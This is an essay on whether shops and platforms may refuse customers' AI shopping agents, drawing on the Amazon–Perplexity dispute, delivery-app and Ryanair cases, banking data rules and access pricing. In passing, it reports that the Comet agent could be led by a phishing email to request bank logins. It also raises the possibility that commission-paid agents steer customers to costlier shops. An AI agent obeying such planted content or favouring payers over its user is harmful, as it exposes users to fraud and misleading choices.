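A shop that faces real competition should probably be free to refuse its customers' agents if it does so openly. That freedom is harder to justify for a site that customers can't easily replace, especially if the site also offers its own agent. Both sides of this debate cite older intermediaries as precedents, but the law on those intermediaries doesn't fully support either side.

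### The case for access

Pattison and colleagues argue that a customer who already has a right to use a service doesn't create a new right by exercising it through an authorised delegate. They compare the delegate to someone who makes medical decisions for an incapacitated patient. That person acts on the patient's authority, so blocking them blocks the patient. By the same reasoning, a shop that would take a customer's order for a pan should take it from the customer's agent, as long as the agent does what the customer asked and keeps to the limits that bind the customer.

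One objection is that sites often forbid customers to share accounts with other people. Pattison and colleagues reply that another person might get something free that they would otherwise have paid for. An AI agent would not buy a pan for itself, so the site loses no sale.

That is true of the software but less so of the company behind it. If customers start every shopping trip by asking an assistant, the assistant's provider gains their attention and the shop becomes one supplier among many.

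The argument also depends on what the customer has a right to. Amazon's customers use its store under a contract that lets Amazon limit agents, so Amazon can say that they have no unrestricted right to pass on to an agent. Pattison and colleagues therefore also need to show that a site should not be allowed to set this condition. They argue that a site shouldn't make access depend on which browser a customer picks, and that an agent is a similar choice of tool. They add that platforms present themselves as neutral meeting places when they want to avoid liability for what users do, and so shouldn't dictate how users reach them. This last argument fits Amazon's marketplace better than Williams Sonoma, which mostly sells its own stock.

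Under their principle of proportional restriction, a site may restrict agents only if the restriction advances its stated aim, no milder measure would achieve the same aim, and the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits. The site also needs evidence of a concrete risk, either from past incidents or from safety tests that show how the harm could happen. Server load, fraud and the privacy of third parties can all justify restrictions, but protecting a competitive position or speculating about what might go wrong can't.

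The principle allows some firm refusals. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist, built on Anthropic's Claude, began editing Wikipedia and writing new pages. Volunteers spotted it, it identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. Pattison and colleagues accept the ban, because hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who check edits, and would also let a support group limit its forum to people.

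Their transparency principle would require sites to disclose which agents they block and why. Otherwise, a customer whose agent keeps failing can't tell whether to switch agents or shops. Pattison and colleagues think the FTC could already pursue a platform for misleading subscribers if it sells subscriptions while quietly blocking agents. Such a case would force the platform to disclose the block but not to lift it.

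They also argue that rules written for scrapers don't suit agents. Most earlier bots did things no person could do, such as copying a competitor's prices in bulk, and served only the company that ran them. An agent can be limited to what its user could do by hand, and it can give ordinary people help they now lack with tasks such as challenging an unfair charge.

The contrast holds for ticket bots but is overstated for some other intermediaries. Budgeting apps and Bidder's Edge served consumers long before AI agents existed, and incumbents fought them too. This weakens the claim that AI agents are a new kind of intermediary, but not the argument from delegation, which would also have applied to budgeting apps.

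Bandara and colleagues simplify delegation to the rule that an agent inherits its user's access, "no more, no less". A subscriber's agent could read what the subscriber has paid for, without a separate subscription. It could not copy a million pages for resale, because no person may do so.

"No more" is hard to apply because many sites rely on human impatience. A shopper might check the price of a pan twice a week, while an agent could check it every minute. The shopper is entitled to make any of those visits but would never make them all. Bandara and colleagues would handle this with rate limits. They also exclude training AI models and collecting content for many users at once, which they think need separate rules. The second exclusion could matter a great deal in retail, because if a provider's agents visit shops for a million customers, the provider could combine the prices they collect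 into a database.

Marro and Torr (2025) argue in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* that dominant platforms have little reason to connect with rivals, because customers who can't easily move their data and contacts tend to stay. Agents can translate between data formats and operate pages designed for people, so they can connect two services even if one has no API. Switching then becomes easier, and platforms have to compete harder. Marro and Torr call this kind of connection "effectively unavoidable".

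That is a prediction, and it doesn't show that sites should accept agents. It also underrates non-technical ways of refusing them, since a site can close accounts or sue. Marro and Torr admit that agents could recreate the problem elsewhere. A company whose agents handle enough business could dictate terms to sites and favour those that pay it.

### The case for refusal

Security is the most widely accepted reason for refusing an agent. Amazon's letter to Perplexity, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), cited a press report that Comet would scan an obvious phishing email, visit the malicious site and ask its user for bank login details. The customer chose that risk by using Comet, but the shop may still have to sort out a hijacked account.

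The letter also gives an example of how an intermediary can create work for a shop. In 2024, before Comet existed, Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature placed customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. If a pan arrived dented, the buyer could have trouble returning it because the order was in someone else's account. According to Kaba, Perplexity agreed in November 2024 to stop.

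Amazon also complains that agents shop badly. According to Retail Dive, it said that third-party agents have no shopping history to draw on and that "the delivery estimates are frequently wrong, the prices are often wrong". Wrong prices are a fair concern, since a customer who expected to pay $40 may blame the shop when the bill is $50. But Amazon could reduce these errors by giving agents accurate data, and in the same remarks it said it expected to find ways to partner with them. Losing personalised recommendations is a weaker reason to refuse agents, because customers can decide for themselves whether they miss them.

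Perplexity says Amazon's real concern is money, and that it is "more interested in serving you ads, sponsored results" and upsells (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Pattison and colleagues doubt that protecting advertising is a legitimate reason to block an agent, because the law lets people use ad blockers. But a right to run an ad blocker doesn't oblige a site to serve the people who run one, and some news sites turn them away. The argument from lost advertising is strongest for such publishers, which may earn nothing else from a reader, whereas a shop still earns its margin on the sale.

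The broadest argument for letting sites refuse agents is that businesses can generally choose whom they deal with, whether or not the agents cause harm. US antitrust law seldom makes businesses help a competitor. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that Verizon did not violate antitrust law by failing to share its telephone network with rivals, even though another statute required it to share. No comparable statute requires shops to admit agents, so Pattison and colleagues concede that agent providers would probably lose an antitrust claim for access, and they want legislators to change the law.

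### Delivery apps and travel agencies

Amazon compares shopping agents to online travel agencies and food delivery apps, which it says already respect a business's decision not to take part.

Delivery apps in California need a restaurant's consent only because state law requires it. Some apps had been listing restaurants without asking and sending drivers to order the food like any other customer. The restaurant might learn about this only when something went wrong. The California Legislature's *Fair Food Delivery Act of 2020* (2020) barred platforms from arranging delivery without an agreement that expressly authorises them to take the restaurant's orders.

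Two technology trade groups objected that restaurants would disappear from the apps during the pandemic until they had signed contracts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee answered in its analysis of the bill, *Food delivery platforms* (2020), that a one-line email could be enough.

Other places relied on general consumer law. In a December 2024 settlement with the FTC and Illinois, Grubhub agreed to list restaurants only with their consent. The FTC alleged that Grubhub had listed as many as 325,000 restaurants without permission, more than half of those on its platform. Menus were out of date, and drivers' payment cards were sometimes declined after the restaurant had cooked the food. When restaurants asked to be removed, Grubhub allegedly tried to sell them paid partnerships. The company paid $25 million to settle these and other charges but "categorically" denied the FTC's allegations,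 according to OPB's *Grubhub to pay $25M in deceptive practices settlement with Illinois attorney general* (2024).

Amazon is therefore right about the rule in California, although delivery apps did not adopt it voluntarily. But the rule may not suit AI agents. When an agent uses a shop's own checkout, it gets the current price, and the shop takes the payment and sends the goods. This prevents most of the harms in the Grubhub case, although customers may still blame the shop for an agent's mistake. California's definition covers businesses that submit orders and arrange the delivery, so it may not cover an agent that fills in a restaurant's own order form and leaves the restaurant to deliver. The comparison with delivery apps fits Buy with Pro much better than it fits Comet.

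The California bill's sponsor also wanted to protect family restaurants from large technology companies. Amazon is hardly in the same position as those restaurants, but a small kitchenware shop that receives orders from Google's or OpenAI's agents might be.

Amazon's own Buy for Me agent has not always met this standard. Masters says in the trade podcast *Amazon Wants Your Store Open* that the agent has offered products from brands that chose not to sell on Amazon.

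Travel agencies are a worse example for Amazon, because some of them ignored an airline's refusal for years. Ryanair objected that booking sites added charges and made it hard to contact passengers, according to The Irish Times' *US court rules in favour of Ryanair against Booking.com in screen-scraping case* (2024). Ryanair's American lawsuit ended in a commercial deal. Corry reports that in Ireland, eDreams has given a permanent undertaking not to use Ryanair's platform for travel agents, while the main case continues.

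The Italian Competition Authority fined Ryanair €255.8 million for abusing a dominant position, as it announced in *Ryanair DAC and its parent company Ryanair Holdings plc fined* (2025). Ryanair carried 38% to 40% of passengers on routes to and from Italy. From April 2023 it required facial recognition for passengers who had booked through an agency. Later that year it blocked agencies' payment methods and deleted accounts in bulk. It then pressed agencies to sign contracts that limited their ability to combine its flights with other services. Ryanair said it would appeal, according to DW's *Ryanair faces massive fine in Italy over 'abusive strategy'* (2025).

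The authority thought the APIs that Ryanair made available in April 2025 could restore competition if Ryanair implemented them properly, and it did not give travel agencies a right to scrape. The case did not involve AI agents, but an AI agent that builds a trip from two airlines' flights does what the agencies wanted to do. A dominant airline that obstructed such an agent in similar ways could face a similar complaint in the EU.

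### How far the banking precedent goes

Supporters of access can point to Europe, where banks must admit licensed intermediaries without a contract, while supporters of refusal can point to the US, where banks and aggregators negotiated terms and JPMorgan now charges fees. Both examples come from banking, where legislators gave customers a claim to their own account data, though the American version remains unenforced.

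A customer has no claim to a shop's list of saucepans, or to its prices and photographs. But last year's order is a record about the customer, and the agent needs it to find the right pan. Marro and Torr note that EU data protection law includes a right to receive personal data in a machine-readable format. A European customer could use that right to obtain past orders from a shop, although a file that arrives weeks later won't help an agent reorder a pan today. The banking precedent supports access to the order history far better than access to the rest of the store.

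Customers also have fewer alternatives with bank data. If one shop refuses their agent, they can usually buy a pan from another, but only their own bank holds a complete record of their account.

Most bank access in the US also only reads data. A budgeting app that misreads a balance can read it again, but if a shopping agent orders ten pans by mistake, somebody has to send them back. European law does provide a precedent for letting intermediaries act, because it covers companies that start payments. Those companies need a licence and insurance, must identify themselves, and generally need the customer to approve each payment. Pattison and colleagues ask considerably less of agents, only that they identify themselves and be loyal to their users. Anyone who cites Europe as a model for shopping agents should be ready to accept its obligations as well as the right of access.

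The American contracts are not a clear example of free bargaining either, because many banks signed them expecting a federal rule. Shops have no prospect of such a rule, and the main pressure on them is losing sales when agents take customers elsewhere.

### When the site sells its own agent

Amazon blocked Meta's Muse in September and was also planning to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). All of these agents compete with Amazon's own assistant, Rufus. A site in this position that refuses agents keeps its advertising and removes competitors to its assistant.

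A site that favours its own agent may still have real security concerns. Amazon can inspect, repair and switch off Rufus, but not Comet. A fairer test is whether an outside agent could gain access by meeting the same requirements as the site's own agent. The EU's new payment rules apply a similar test to banks' fraud checks. If no outside agent can qualify, whatever its safety record, security is probably not the main reason for refusing them.

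US antitrust law offers a narrow route against a site that refuses its customers' agents. Pattison and colleagues cite C.R. Bard, a medical company that redesigned its biopsy gun so that competitors' needles no longer fit. Courts have sometimes condemned such redesigns when their only purpose was to exclude rivals. A shop that redesigned its checkout only to break outside agents might lose for the same reason. But a shop could usually show some other benefit. Keeping its advertising income makes commercial sense even if no rival agent exists, so the argument would probably fail against Amazon.

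Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of an AI AGENT Act in June 2026. Its full title refers to access, gatekeepers and "nondiscriminatory transfer". Pattison and colleagues consider the draft close to their own proposals.

The largest agent providers may become gatekeepers too. California's labour federation complained in 2020 that delivery platforms could respond to a restaurant's objections by sending its customers to a competitor. The provider of an assistant that millions of people use could do the same to a shop that refused its terms. Being able to refuse agents gives a small shop some bargaining power, which a universal duty to admit them would remove.

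This is a good reason to tie any duty to market power. Most sites could then refuse agents as long as they disclosed it, while a dominant site would have to show a concrete risk and apply its rules to its own agent. The drawback is that enforcement can be slow. The Italian authority announced its fine 32 months after Ryanair's conduct began, and a refused agent provider could go out of business in that time. Legislators could name the covered companies in advance, as the UK did when it ordered nine banks to open their accounts, but they would have to revise the list as markets changed.

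### What agents should pay

A site that admits agents still has to settle the price of access, and a high enough price has the same effect as a ban. The earlier disputes produced four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Where it appears | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free by law | The site bears the cost | EU payment accounts | The site builds the cheapest interface that regulators will accept |
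| Negotiated fee | The intermediary pays the site | JPMorgan and the aggregators | The site prices out small firms and competitors |
| Free up to a limit | The intermediary pays for heavy use | The CFPB's reported plan | The free allowance is too small, or the price above it has no cap |
| Commission | The site pays the intermediary | Delivery apps | The intermediary favours sites that pay more |

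An agent's provider pays the site under an access fee but is paid by the site under a commission. Suppose an agent makes 40 requests to a shop before buying a $60 pan. If the shop charges two cents a request, the provider pays it 80 cents. With a 5% commission, the shop pays the provider $3 instead. Who pays depends on who needs the other more. Aggregators can't do without the largest bank, but many restaurants felt they couldn't do without the delivery apps.

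A commission gives the provider a reason to want the sale and costs the shop nothing when the agent only browses. But it may also lead the agent to recommend the wrong pan. If a second shop sells the same pan for $62 and pays 10%, the provider earns $6.20 by sending the customer there and only $3 by sending them to the first shop, where they would save $2. Marro and Torr want agents to log which services they considered and why they chose one, so that somebody could check for this. Commissions can also climb. Delivery apps often charged restaurants up to 30%, which would be $18 on the pan, and Seattle, Washington and New York imposed caps. California later stopped platforms from marking up restaurants' prices, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Food delivery platforms* (2024).

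For ordinary shopping, a free allowance of requests seems the best starting point. A shop doesn't charge people to look at its pages, and an agent that visits about as often as its user would adds little to the shop's costs. Bandara and colleagues propose similar tiers, with free but rate-limited access for personal agents, inherited access for subscribers and negotiated licences for companies training AI. The shop could charge for requests beyond the allowance, such as those from an agent that checks a price every minute.

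The allowance works less well for a publisher that depends on advertising, since even one visit from an agent may replace a reader who would have seen the ads. Pattison and colleagues suggest that agents could pay small sums for individual articles. People have disliked deciding whether each article is worth a few cents, and an agent could decide for them within a budget. If no price is both low enough for agents to pay and high enough to replace the lost advertising, the publisher has a better reason than most shops to keep agents out.
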